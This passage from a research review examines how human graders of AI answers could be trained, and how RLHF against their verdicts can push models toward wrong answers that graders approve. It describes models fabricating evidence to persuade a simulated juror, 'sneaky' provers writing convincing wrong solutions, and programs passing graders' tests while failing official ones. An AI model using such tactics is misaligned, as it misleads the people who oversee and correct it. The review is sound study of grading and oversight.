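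*When Detection Fails* (2025) also found that people had more difficulty recognising tweets from a fine-tuned model (one given additional training) than tweets from the model it was based on. Developers who retrain a model could therefore make lessons on recognising its style out of date without meaning to fool anyone.

### Whether people treat "machine-written" and "false" as the same

JudgeGPT, a website for research on news, has participants read a short news item and use separate sliders to judge whether a person or a machine wrote it and whether it is legitimate or fake. The items include true and false ones from both kinds of author. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) report on 2,318 judgements by 1,054 participants, who couldn't reliably tell machine-written items from human-written ones and rated both about equally authentic.

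These results are weak evidence, because about 98% of the items were machine-written. If the judgements were spread evenly over the items, fewer than 50 were of human-written ones. The reported numbers are also inconsistent. Loth and colleagues say each participant judged at least five items, but 1,054 participants would then have made at least 5,270 judgements, which is more than the reported total.

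Participants' general attitudes towards source and authenticity did seem to be related. *Eroding the Truth-Default* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), which covers 154 JudgeGPT participants, describes a sceptical group who tended to call items both machine-written and fake, and a trusting group who tended to call them human and legitimate. In signal detection terms, this looks like a response bias that affects both sliders. It doesn't show that a person who finds a particular item machine-like also finds it less believable, since neither paper reports how the two ratings of the same item were related.

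People who said they were familiar with fake news scored better on both source and authenticity, with correlations of 0.35 and 0.29. A shared skill might explain this, but general suspicion could also explain the source correlation, because someone who calls every item machine-written will be right about the source 98% of the time. Familiarity was also self-reported, and nobody trained the participants, so the result doesn't show that learning one skill improves the other.

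The two judgements may also change differently over a session. In the larger sample, accuracy rose over the first 15 to 20 items, then fell after about 30 as participants increasingly answered "fake". The earlier paper mentions an analysis in which tired participants got worse at recognising fake news but stayed fairly steady at recognising AI text. If that holds up, a grader late in a long shift could still recognise a model's style but make more mistakes about whether its answers are right.

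### What people learn from feedback

The Czech experiment is good evidence that people can improve with feedback in a single sitting, even when nobody tells them which cues to use. Feedback also helped in some of the misinformation trials. But people learn the distinction they get feedback on, which in the Czech experiment was between human and machine authors. Participants mostly learned stylistic cues, and a model's correct and wrong answers can share the same style.

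The same kind of practice could train graders if they got feedback on whether each answer was correct. It would work only if correct and wrong answers differed in some way that graders could notice, or if graders learned through practice how to check answers.

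## Teaching people where models go wrong and how to check answers

The style of an answer often doesn't show whether it is wrong, but the kind of question may give a hint, because models get some kinds wrong more often than others. Graders could learn which kinds those are. They could also learn to check an answer against evidence, on any topic.

### Lessons on a model's weak spots

Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, developed software that produces lessons on an AI's weak spots. It searches records of people doing a task with and without the AI's help for groups of similar items on which people should trust the AI more or less than they do. A language model then describes each group in words. During the lesson, people try an item from each group and find out whether they and the AI were right. They then read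 the group's description and see how accurate people and the AI usually are on such items. At the end, they repeat the items they got wrong.

The researchers tested the lessons on two tasks. In one, participants said whether blurred photographs of roads showed a traffic light, with help from image-recognition software. In the other, they answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a set of exam-style questions on 57 subjects, after seeing GPT-3.5's answer and its one-sentence explanation. The exam task is fairly close to grading because people had to decide whether to accept a model's answer, but if they rejected it, they also had to find the right one.

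| Who answered | Traffic lights: correct | Exam questions: correct |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with the AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with the AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| People with the AI and advice on each item | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| People with the AI, after lessons, with advice on each item | 79.9% | 73.7% |

The lessons raised accuracy on traffic lights by 5.4 percentage points (p = 0.042 after correction for multiple tests) but made no difference on the exam questions. Advice beside each exam question, without lessons, seemed to make people do worse, but the difference was not significant after the correction. Every participant had also read a fact sheet about the AI, including its average accuracy, so the experiments measured only what the lessons added to the fact sheet.

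Mozannar and colleagues suggest two reasons for the failure on exam questions. GPT-3.5's explanations often included a statement that the question lacked necessary information, so people already had a warning not to trust the answer. GPT-3.5 was also much more accurate than the participants were on their own. Suppose it gets 50% of questions right in its weakest subject and a person working alone would get 40%. Someone who learns about this weakness and stops following the model will score 10 points lower. A grader can avoid this problem, because rejecting a wrong answer doesn't require knowing the right one. The exam scores may therefore understate how much such lessons would help with grading.

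### Predicting when a model will fail

Stringham and colleagues looked into why the lessons had failed and found that the software's descriptions were often poor. They used several methods to describe known weaknesses of language models, then scored each description from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the weakness. Mozannar's method averaged 3.25 at best, and a description that scores 3 often leaves out something important. Giving GPT-4o the questions a model had got wrong and asking what they had in common worked better in most cases.

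Better descriptions of a model's failures might make training more effective. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of research on how people deal with AI errors, reports an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong in which descriptions of an AI's failures helped people catch its errors in three kinds of task. But according to Mozannar and colleagues, that experiment used simulated AI models and made-up descriptions, so the descriptions could fit the errors exactly.

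Stringham and colleagues also retested the lessons that had failed on exam questions, using a different measure. They asked 20 people whether they would use the AI for each of 20 questions, with "uncertain" as a third option. The participants then took the lesson and judged the same questions again. Eighteen of them improved, and the average gain was large (d = 0.88, p = 0.0009).

This is weak evidence of transfer, because people saw the same questions twice and no control group repeated them without the lesson. Also, the participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends. The researchers had first tried recruiting online, but in that pilot some people gave nonsensical reasons and others misunderstood the task.

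The scoring probably inflated the gain too. Five of each person's questions matched none of the taught patterns, and the right response to these was apparently "uncertain". Nobody got these right before the lesson, when they couldn't have known the patterns, but people got 63% of them right afterwards. Because these were a quarter of the questions, that improvement added about 16 points to the average score. The overall gain was about 20 points for people without graduate-level training in computer science and 11 for the others, so these five questions may account for most of it.

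Accuracy also varied a great deal between subjects:

| Subject | Correct predictions before | Correct predictions after |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| Sociology | 33% | 67% |
| High-school statistics | 50% | 31% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

The lesson mentioned the three subjects that improved but not the three that got worse. People were taught that GPT-3.5 did well on questions related to sociology, and they seem to have assumed that this included moral scenarios. They expected the model to fail on 16 of those questions before the lesson, but only three afterwards. They also seem to have applied a warning about quantitative calculations to machine learning and statistics. The first mistake would lead a grader to approve more wrong answers, and the second to reject more correct ones. The coverage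 calculations assumed that people recognise a taught pattern only where it occurs, but here people also saw it elsewhere.

### Why such lessons go out of date

A lesson on weak spots describes the errors of one version of one model. Stringham and colleagues found five weak skills for GPT-3.5 in school mathematics, but GPT-4o had only one. Someone who had memorised the five would be suspicious of many correct answers from GPT-4o.

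Suppose a model gets half of fraction problems wrong, and graders learn to reject its answers to them. The developers then improve the model until it gets only one in ten wrong. Graders who still follow the lesson will reject nine correct answers for every wrong one. Lessons will probably go out of date like this often, since developers have good reason to work on the weaknesses that are easiest to describe. Mozannar's method also needs new records of people working with the model after each update, which takes time and money.

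Lessons on persuasion tactics can also become outdated if retraining changes how a model argues. But an appeal to fear still isn't evidence in a new model's answer, whereas a warning that models make mistakes with fractions can become false.

### Letting people experience failures

Another approach, from research on people who supervise machines, is to have trainees experience the machine's failures. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008), 24 people ran a simulated industrial process with an automated aid that raised an alarm when something went wrong and then diagnosed the fault. During training, some participants experienced faults that didn't trigger the alarm, while others only heard that the aid might fail.

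People who had experienced missed alarms made fewer omission errors, in which someone overlooks a problem because the machine gives no warning. They made about as many commission errors as the others, in which someone follows the machine's wrong advice. Approving a wrong answer is closer to a commission error. The training may not have reduced commission errors because participants had seen the alarm fail but not the diagnosis, and so didn't become more cautious about the diagnosis. But the experiment had only 24 participants, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

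*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of such research, goes further, concluding that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". Automation bias is the tendency to make both kinds of error when relying on an imperfect machine, and the review found it in experts as well as beginners. The conclusion is too strong if taken literally, since Bahner's training reduced omission errors and the traffic-light lessons later raised accuracy. But it is a good reason not to expect much from telling graders that models make mistakes.

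### Why checking should carry over better

Lessons on persuasion tactics or models' weak spots help graders catch errors that resemble the ones taught. Checking an answer against evidence can also catch kinds of errors they have never seen.

Take the question of which planet is closest to Earth on average. A grader can treat the orbits as circles and calculate each planet's distance from Earth in four positions. The planet is on Earth's side of the Sun in one, on the far side in another, and a quarter turn away in the other two. In astronomical units, with orbits of 0.72 for Venus and 0.39 for Mercury, this gives:

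- Venus: (0.28 + 1.72 + 1.23 + 1.23) / 4 ≈ 1.12
- Mercury: (0.61 + 1.39 + 1.07 + 1.07) / 4 ≈ 1.04

The quarter-turn distances come from Pythagoras's theorem. The distance for Venus, for example, is the square root of 1² + 0.72². Four positions give only a rough average, but it is enough to show that Mercury is closer.

This calculation refutes all four invented answers about Venus, whether they rely on the insult, the made-up NASA analysis, the selected distances or the false step, because it tests the conclusion they share. A grader who used it would also approve an answer that correctly named Mercury while sneering at people who say Venus.

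Working out or looking up the answer to the question is safer than checking each sentence of the model's answer, because an answer that gives only selected evidence would pass that check.

Unlike general suspicion, checking can also reduce both kinds of grading error. Suppose the hypothetical grader, who approves 50% of wrong answers and rejects 16% of correct ones, has rates of 20% and 5% on the answers they check.

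| Share of answers checked | False approval rate | False rejection rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 16% | 0.99 |
| 10% | 47% | 15% | 1.12 |
| 50% | 35% | 10.5% | 1.64 |
| All | 20% | 5% | 2.49 |

The table is based on the assumption that graders choose at random which answers to check. In practice they would probably check the answers they doubt, and they may never doubt a convincing wrong answer. Blanchard and colleagues distinguish between doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it. People can doubt an answer without checking it, or check it and still miss the error. Most studies in their review measured whether people relied on the answer, but few measured doubt or checking directly, so it is often unclear which step failed.

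The evidence also doesn't yet fully support the argument for checking. A direct test would train graders on some kinds of model error and then test them on others. Neither Mozannar's team nor Stringham's ran such a test, and Blanchard and colleagues leave to future research what training would help people recognise the riskier parts of an AI's output.

### What careful users do

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, recorded how 77 people worked with a chatbot based on GPT-4. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to include plausible falsehoods and to stand by them if challenged. In 15-minute sessions, participants ranked equipment for surviving on the moon or in a desert, summarised a 700-word scientific article and planned a trip to Copenhagen. For the summary and the trip, the researchers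 counted how many of the falsehoods remained in the finished work.

People who relied less on the falsehoods tended to read the task carefully before using the chatbot, and some already had a rough answer in mind. They pasted less of its text and edited what they pasted. In the ranking task, one of them asked the chatbot about conditions on the moon and used the answer to decide how useful each item would be. People who relied on the falsehoods more often pasted whole paragraphs or went back to the chatbot for each item in the ranking.

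Doubt alone didn't protect people from wrong answers. Nine participants who relied heavily on the chatbot would pause over the task, then write and rewrite a question to the chatbot. One participant said, "I discussed with it the reasons for my disagreement, and it convinced me." Asking a model to justify its answer is a poor check, because the justification may repeat the error and adds no independent evidence.

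These results are correlations. People who were more motivated or knew more may have both read more carefully and caught more falsehoods, so teaching others to read carefully might not help as much as the correlations suggest. We also learn little from the study about looking things up. Participants had a search engine beside the chatbot, but searching is not one of the five behaviour patterns that Liu and colleagues identified.

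The review by Blanchard and colleagues suggests that making answers easier to check helps more than general warnings do. In one experiment they describe, people relied less on wrong answers that came with sources, whereas explanations alone made them rely more on both correct and wrong answers. In another, medical students who saw the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" followed its diagnostic advice about as often as those who didn't. A third, with 400 people, tested a disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words and advice that only implied the answer. All three reduced reliance on wrong advice in at least some cases, but apparently by making people more suspicious overall, since they generally didn't get better at telling good advice from bad.

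### When a chatbot does the checking

People might learn to check claims by watching a chatbot do it. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 67 people in three sessions over four weeks. In each session, participants judged whether four news pictures with headlines were real or fake. They then discussed each one with a chatbot that could search the web, and judged it again. Finally, they judged new items without help.

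Accuracy rose by about 21 percentage points when people had the chatbot's help. But the researchers had first removed the six of 55 items that their system got wrong, so participants never discussed an item it was known to misjudge. A grader using such a chatbot would not have its errors removed in advance.

The benefit didn't carry over to new items. When people judged these alone, just after using the chatbot, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0. Almost all of the fall came from fake items, where accuracy dropped by about 13 points from one session to the next. Accuracy on real items hardly changed. If we treat fake items as wrong answers and real items as correct ones, people approved more wrong answers and rejected about as many correct ones, so they became worse at telling the two apart.

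The chatbot may not have caused this. No comparison group did the same tasks without it, so the study can't rule out that participants were more tired or less interested by the last session. Accuracy at the start of each session, before anyone had used the chatbot, fell by only 6.8 points over the month, a change that was not significant. The study therefore shows no lasting improvement and is only weak evidence of lasting harm.

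The format may explain why people didn't improve. One participant said the chatbot stressed the need to compare several sources but did the comparing itself, "so I was fairly passive". People whose chatbot asked guiding questions detected fakes somewhat better afterwards (r = 0.29, p = 0.047), though this was one of many correlations the researchers tested. Courses for graders could have them do the checks themselves and then tell them whether their verdicts were right. Rani and colleagues didn't test that, and judging whether a news picture is fake is quite different from judging whether an answer is correct.

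### Time, expertise and misleading evidence

Checking takes time, and Wen and colleagues' graders had only three minutes per question. The four-position calculation could use up most of that, even for someone who knew how to do it. Other checks take seconds, such as using a search function to see whether a passage contains the words an answer claims to quote from it. A developer could also pay for more time per answer, but would then get fewer verdicts for the same money.

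Subject expertise is harder to provide. Pythagoras's theorem is school mathematics, but the grader first has to realise that the average distance depends on the whole orbit. A short course can teach people to ask what evidence would settle a question, but they may need to know the subject to identify that evidence. Checking skills should carry over more easily from one kind of error to another than from one subject to another, such as from history to organic chemistry.

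Even people with the time and expertise to check answers don't always do so. Blanchard and colleagues cite courts that have penalised lawyers for submitting documents with AI-generated references to cases that don't exist. Lawyers know how to look up a case, which is about as simple as a check can be. By May 2026, one public database had collected 1,434 legal cases involving such fabricated material. The database count doesn't show how often lawyers fail to check, because nobody counts the false references they catch in time.

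The evidence can also mislead graders. Looking up a source shows whether it exists, but not whether the model quoted it selectively. A grader who searches for the planet closest to Earth may find pages that say Venus, because people make that mistake too. And if graders always use the same check, a model trained on their approval can learn to pass it without being right. In Wen and colleagues' research, for example, incorrect programs passed the graders' own tests.

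## What happens when a model is optimised against trained graders

Trials of tactic training use a fixed set of headlines or claims, which stay the same however people rate them. Graders are in a different position, because developers use their verdicts to retrain the model whose answers they judge. The argument that this retraining will wear away the benefit of tactic training goes as follows:

1. Graders who have learned to spot persuasion tactics still approve some wrong answers.
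2. RLHF rewards a model when graders approve its answer, whether or not the answer is correct.
3. Optimisation pressure makes the model give more of the kinds of answer that graders approve most often.
4. The wrong answers that remain will therefore tend to be ones that trained graders miss, so a gain measured on a fixed set of answers overstates the protection.

Trained graders miss some wrong answers. Even after the full briefing by Guo and colleagues, people's AUC was only 0.80. Ordinary RLHF rewards a model for answers that graders approve, although developers can reward correctness directly where they can check it, for instance by running a program. The effect of optimising against trained graders is less certain, because they approve correct answers too, so a model might win more approval by being right more often.

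### How selection can cancel the gain

In the earlier coverage example, 80% of a model's wrong answers contained a tactic that graders had been trained to spot. Trained graders approved 20% of those answers and 50% of the rest, which is 26% of all the wrong answers. Untrained graders approved 50%.

Now suppose the developers keep only the approved answers and train the model to imitate them. Each kind of wrong answer then becomes more or less common in proportion to how often graders approve it:

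new tactic-free share = old tactic-free share × 50% / false approval rate

After one round, the tactic-free share is 20% × 50% / 26%, or about 38%. The same calculation gives the later rounds:

| Rounds of training | Tactic-free share of wrong answers | False approval rate, trained graders |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 26% |
| 1 | 38% | 32% |
| 2 | 61% | 38% |
| 3 | 80% | 44% |
| 4 | 91% | 47% |

Untrained graders approve half of both kinds of wrong answer, so their false approval rate stays at 50%. The advantage of tactic training shrinks from 24 percentage points to about three. The trained graders haven't forgotten what they learned, and if retested on the original answers, they would still approve only 26% of the wrong ones.

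Developers train the model to imitate answers that graders approved, and trained graders approve wrong answers more often when those answers contain no persuasion tactics. The model can therefore come to produce more of these answers without knowing about the course or intending to deceive anyone.

The example leaves out several things. One is RLHF's usual penalty for straying from the starting point, which can stop the shift early. In the form that *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* describes, training maximises the average of

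reward − β × log(new probability of the answer / old probability)

where a larger β holds the model closer to where it started. If the reward is the graders' approval rate, the best the model can do is to multiply the odds of a tactic-free wrong answer, compared with one that uses a tactic, by e^(0.3/β). (The 0.3 is the difference between 50% and 20%.) With β = 1, the false approval rate would stop at about 28%. With β = 0.1, it would reach about 45%.

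The example also treats all tactic-free wrong answers as equally convincing. In practice, graders would approve some of them far more often than others, and optimising the model would favour those. The false approval rate could then rise above 50%, so the rate for untrained graders isn't an upper limit.

### Whether being right is the easier way to win approval

The biggest omission is the correct answers. Suppose 800 of the model's 1,000 answers are correct, and trained and untrained graders both approve 84% of those. If all answers become more or less common in proportion to how often graders approve them, about 0.7% of answers are wrong after four rounds with trained graders, compared with about 3.0% with untrained graders.

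Trained graders still end up approving 47% of the wrong answers they see, but they see hardly any. Their verdicts have also made the model more accurate than untrained graders' verdicts would have. On this calculation, tactic training has a lasting benefit, even though the graders lose most of their advantage in judging the remaining errors.

This only works if the model sometimes gives the correct answer. If it always gets a question wrong, training can select only among wrong answers, and the table above applies. A model that improves quickly on easy questions could therefore become more misleading on hard ones, where developers are least able to check the graders' judgements.

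### What happened to human graders in 2024

Wen and colleagues measured how often people approved wrong answers from models before and after RLHF. They used the reading questions described at the start and a programming task. In the programming task, ten students, most of them in computer science or electronic engineering, had ten minutes to decide whether a Python program solved a problem correctly. They could run the program on tests they wrote themselves. The models had about seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

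The researchers trained models with three rewards. For the reading questions, they trained one reward model on verdicts from people who had judged similar answers without a time limit, and another on preferences from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model. They had noticed that graders mostly relied on a few simple tests, so they rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests for each problem.

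| Task and reward | False approval rate before and after RLHF | All wrong verdicts before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 41.0%, 65.1% | 42.9%, 58.5% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | 46.7%, 70.2% | 40.8%, 48.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6%, 47.9% | 31.3%, 45.7% |

Graders approved between 6 and 14 percentage points more answers after RLHF, but the share of correct answers hardly changed. Wen and colleagues calculated the false approval rates on questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so a change in the mix of questions can't explain the rise in false approvals. Lower effort doesn't explain it either, because people judging the reading questions used their full three minutes both before and after RLHF, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF.

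The model's wrong answers changed in several ways after RLHF. On the question about open-access journals, the original model argued vaguely that publishers could invest the money they would have made from subscriptions. After RLHF, the model gave the same wrong answer but supported it with the quoted statistics. Other arguments before RLHF started by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, whereas later arguments defended the same answer throughout. Some of the later arguments used real passages from the text selectively, or made causal errors that were harder to notice.

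After RLHF, incorrect programs were harder to read and more likely to pass the graders' own tests. In one case, the RLHF model's program passed 26.8% of the official tests but every test the grader wrote. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests but failed the grader's first test. Graders also often began by looking for code that would crash on unusual inputs, and the RLHF model's programs contained less of it.

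As in the worked example, errors that graders knew how to find became rarer while others remained. But these graders had only practised on ten items to learn the interface, and nobody had taught them persuasion tactics, so the experiment is evidence about their existing habits. It is unknown whether a course on tactics would have kept the false approval rate lower.

A further test suggests the reward was responsible. When Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for correctness instead, it became more accurate, and false approval rose much less. On the reading questions, this model's explanations were often unconvincing, and graders tended to choose "not sure".

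### Bugs in the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and argued that major bugs may explain much of the result. They reported three main problems:

- The reward models for the reading questions saw the question, the possible answers and the argument, but never the passage. They could judge whether an argument sounded good but had little way of telling whether it was right.
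- The model that answered the questions saw only the first 482 tokens of each passage, out of about 5,000 on average. GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question.
- The code also cut off about a third of the programming problems and limited programs to 384 tokens. The limit may have encouraged dense code that was hard to read.

In most cases, then, the model couldn't have found the correct answer to a reading question, and the reward model couldn't have recognised it, so training was close to having only wrong answers to choose from. Chandna and colleagues found that the trained model gave the same letter, always A or always B, about 98% of the time.

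They then reran the reading experiment with the Chatbot Arena reward, using a newer model, Llama 3.1, and giving both it and the reward model the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they kept the newer model but went back to shortened passages that were hidden from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance. It had fallen as the reward rose when they reran the original code, but this time it did not, so the choice of model or other changes to the set-up must account for part of the difference.

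According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen's team replied that they limited the information deliberately, because real graders also can't read everything. This is a reasonable defence of withholding the passage from the reward model, since a grader with three minutes may well judge an argument without finding the relevant part of the text. It is less convincing for the model that writes the answers, because a developer has no reason to hide the passage from it. The critics also say that Wen's paper never mentions the missing passage. An appendix table does list the reward models' inputs without the passage, but a reader could easily overlook this.

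The critics accept that optimising for human feedback gives a model an incentive to mislead people. They say this has already happened in products that companies optimised for users' feedback, and they consider the risk plausible for future models. They dispute how much Wen and colleagues' results reveal about RLHF with hired graders.

Their rerun supports the reply that being right can be the easier way to win approval. But it didn't include human graders, so nobody knows how convincing the 28% of answers that were still wrong would have been. Suppose the share of wrong answers that graders approved had still risen from 46.7% to 70.2%, as in the original experiment. Answers that were both wrong and approved would have fallen from about 24% to 20% of the total, because fewer answers were wrong. The model would have been more useful overall, but its errors would have been harder to catch.

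A reward model that sees the argument but not the passage can learn that graders reject appeals to fear, which are visible in the text, but not that they reject quotations that don't appear in the passage. Even if trained graders both spotted tactics and checked sources, such a reward model would mainly penalise the tactics, and push the model being optimised towards wrong answers argued without them.

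### A more sceptical audience

No published experiment appears to have trained a model on the verdicts of people who had learned to spot persuasion tactics. Guo and colleagues ran an adversarial test, but they gave the writer of the falsehoods fixed instructions and used simulated judges.

Some experiments do optimise models to persuade other models. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) found that reinforcement learning made even small models significantly more persuasive. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) also examined how its models became more persuasive. Its main task was based on 1,221 criminal trials at the Old Bailey, a London court, between 1674 and 1913. A small model played the prosecutor and received a fixed list of evidence. After each of three exchanges, a larger model playing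 a juror gave its probability of convicting. The prosecutor's reward depended almost entirely on how much this probability rose.

After training, the prosecutor invented more than four times as many pieces of evidence per game as before. The effect was stronger against a "stubborn" juror, who began with a 10% probability of convicting, than against a neutral one, who began at 50%. The prosecutor invented evidence in 73% of games after training against the neutral juror and in nearly all games after training against the stubborn one.

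If people react as the simulated juror did, courses that make graders more suspicious without improving their judgement could increase the pressure on models to fabricate. But the stubborn juror only started with a lower belief and hadn't learned about any tactics. The prosecutor also had to argue for conviction in every case, so it couldn't earn its reward by reaching the right verdict, as a model answering questions can by giving the right answer.

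Wei and colleagues also asked the trained models whether their own invented evidence was true. The models accepted more of it as true as training went on, even though the later inventions were easier to recognise as false. So some of the fabrication seems to have happened because the models could not tell what was in the evidence, which fits the claim that a model can become more misleading without intending to deceive.

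The best remedy that Wei and colleagues tried combined guidance on honest persuasion, examples of it, and a penalty for 11 misleading strategies. Graders who reject answers that use tactics they were taught to spot impose a similar penalty, so training a model on their verdicts could at least reduce its use of those tactics. But Wei and colleagues' penalty also covered invented evidence, which another model identified by comparing claims with the list. Graders who can recognise only tactics can't penalise invented evidence that looks real.

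### Retraining the judge each round

If a model adapts to its judge, the judge could also adapt to the model. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, tested this with two models. The "prover" wrote solutions to school mathematics problems, and a smaller "verifier" scored how likely each solution was to be correct. Each round had three steps:

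1. The verifier learned to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using an answer key.
2. The prover trained against this verifier in two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earned reward for correct solutions that the verifier found convincing. In the "sneaky" role, it earned reward for incorrect solutions that the verifier found convincing.
3. The researchers added the prover's new solutions to the training material and trained a new verifier from the same starting point.

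The sneaky prover needed more and more training to fool each new verifier. Its mistakes also became subtler, going from obvious nonsense in early solutions to errors such as a single mistake in turning a sentence into an equation.

Kirchner and colleagues then had 75 people judge the solutions, with 45 seconds for each. They analysed almost 16,000 verdicts after dropping four graders who did no better than chance. Graders judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and more quickly in later rounds. By the end, they judged them about as well as the untrained prover's solutions, although the helpful prover solved many more problems correctly. But when the researchers rewarded another model only for correct answers, its solutions became long and hard to follow, and graders judged them less accurately.

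In a pilot with ten graders, human accuracy on the sneaky prover's solutions fell from round to round. The graders had a minute per solution and saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue could have caused part of the fall and practice could have hidden part of it. The result is weak evidence that errors which fool a better verifier are also harder for people to find.

The graders received no training between rounds, and nobody told them whether their verdicts were right. Their better results on helpful solutions came from changes in the solutions. Prover-verifier training could therefore help graders, but these results don't show that people can improve from round to round as the verifier did.

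### When only approval counts

Kirchner and colleagues also tried a version closer to ordinary RLHF, in which the prover had no assigned role and earned reward only for convincing the verifier. They ran each round until fewer than 20% of the prover's solutions were correct. At first, being right was the easier way to win approval, but the prover later found wrong solutions that scored well.

Retraining the verifier on these solutions usually delayed the next collapse. With verifiers of a suitable size, the collapses stopped happening within the 8,000 training steps the researchers allowed. This is encouraging for retraining judges, but in the pilot, people judged solutions from successive rounds of this version about equally well, even as the verifier improved.

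The results also depended on the verifier's capability relative to the prover's. In the main version of the game, a verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power made training unstable, and the solutions degenerated into repetitive text. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust either, perhaps because the sneaky prover could predict its mistakes too easily. These experiments don't show how a human grader with three minutes would compare with these verifiers.

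With one of the rewards that Kirchner and colleagues tried, helpful and sneaky solutions quickly developed different styles. The researchers suspect that the verifier then learned to recognise the style and made less progress at recognising errors. People taking a course could also learn to recognise style rather than errors if the wrong answers came from a model told to mislead and the correct ones came from an ordinary model. A course for graders should therefore take both kinds of answer from the model whose answers they will judge.

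### Separating correct answers from clear explanations

Prover-verifier training makes a model's solutions easier to check but somewhat less accurate. According to *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026), the helpful prover in Kirchner and colleagues' experiment solved about 60% of the problems, while a model rewarded only for correctness solved about 80%. Kim and Lee tried to avoid this loss by dividing the work between two models. A "solver" learns to find correct answers, and a "translator" rewrites each solution so that a verifier can check it. The researchers reward the translator for keeping the solver's answer. A sneaky version of the translator tries to make incorrect answers convincing, and the researchers retrain the verifier on the output of both translators.

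On a test of 1,024 problems, the solver got 57.0% right and the translator 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for Kim and Lee's own version of the ordinary game. Part of this difference may be because the prover in the ordinary game had no chance to reason before writing its solution. The game ran for only two rounds, and the researchers didn't test whether people could judge the rewritten solutions more accurately.

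The translator kept the solver's answer almost every time, even when it was wrong, so about 43% of its solutions still reached the wrong result. The rewriting helps graders if it makes the errors easier to see, but if it only makes the solutions look tidier, graders may approve more wrong answers than before.

### Could human graders keep up?

Developers who repeat RLHF already collect new verdicts on the latest model's answers, but they use those verdicts to retrain the reward model, not the graders. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* tested four such rounds. The reward model became harder to exploit, especially when the researchers kept the data from all earlier rounds. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a little exploitation remained after the fourth.

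That study used a large model in place of human graders and treated its preferences as the truth. New verdicts therefore always brought the reward model closer to the right standard, which won't happen if human graders keep approving convincing wrong answers.

To retrain the graders as well, developers would have to add a course to each round. They would collect answers from the latest model, have experts establish which are correct, ask graders to judge them, and show the graders where they went wrong. The graders' new verdicts would then go into the next round of RLHF. Keeping some older wrong answers in the course would make sense, since a model could return to a tactic that graders had stopped looking for.

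In the worked example, suppose this practice cuts graders' approval of tactic-free wrong answers from 50% to 30%, while they still approve 20% of wrong answers that use tactics. Optimising the model would still favour tactic-free wrong answers, but the false approval rate couldn't rise above 30% unless the model found another kind of wrong answer that graders approved more often. If graders approved 20% of both kinds, optimisation would favour neither. Retraining graders is therefore most useful where it closes the gap between the errors they catch and the ones they miss, whereas more practice on familiar tactics would widen that gap.

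It isn't clear how much people would learn from such a course. Immediate feedback helped the Czech participants recognise machine-written text, but practice on 42 headlines didn't noticeably improve people's judgement of news. Kirchner and colleagues' verifiers learned from thousands of problems, and the researchers could start each round with a new verifier. People learn from far fewer examples and may keep applying rules from an earlier course after the model has changed. Training graders to make specific checks might stay useful for longer, but *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person can misjudge even a prescribed check.

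The practice itself need not be expensive. If 35 graders each spent three minutes on each of 40 new answers, a round would take 70 hours and cost $2,100 to $4,200 at the $1.50 to $3 per verdict that Wen and colleagues paid. The answer key could cost as much again. As a rough guess, it would take three to five people half an hour each per question, or 60 to 100 hours for all 40. The cost of the key doesn't depend on how many graders take the course, but it would be much higher for questions that need a doctor or a research chemist.

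A developer with a reliable answer key could also skip the graders and reward the model for correctness. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, this approach misled people much less. But Kirchner and colleagues found that rewarding correctness can make solutions harder to check, and it isn't possible for questions without a known answer, which most need graders. Graders would have to apply what they learn on questions with a key to those without one. Kirchner and colleagues trained their verifiers on a single set of mathematics problems and didn't test whether the skill carried over to other subjects.
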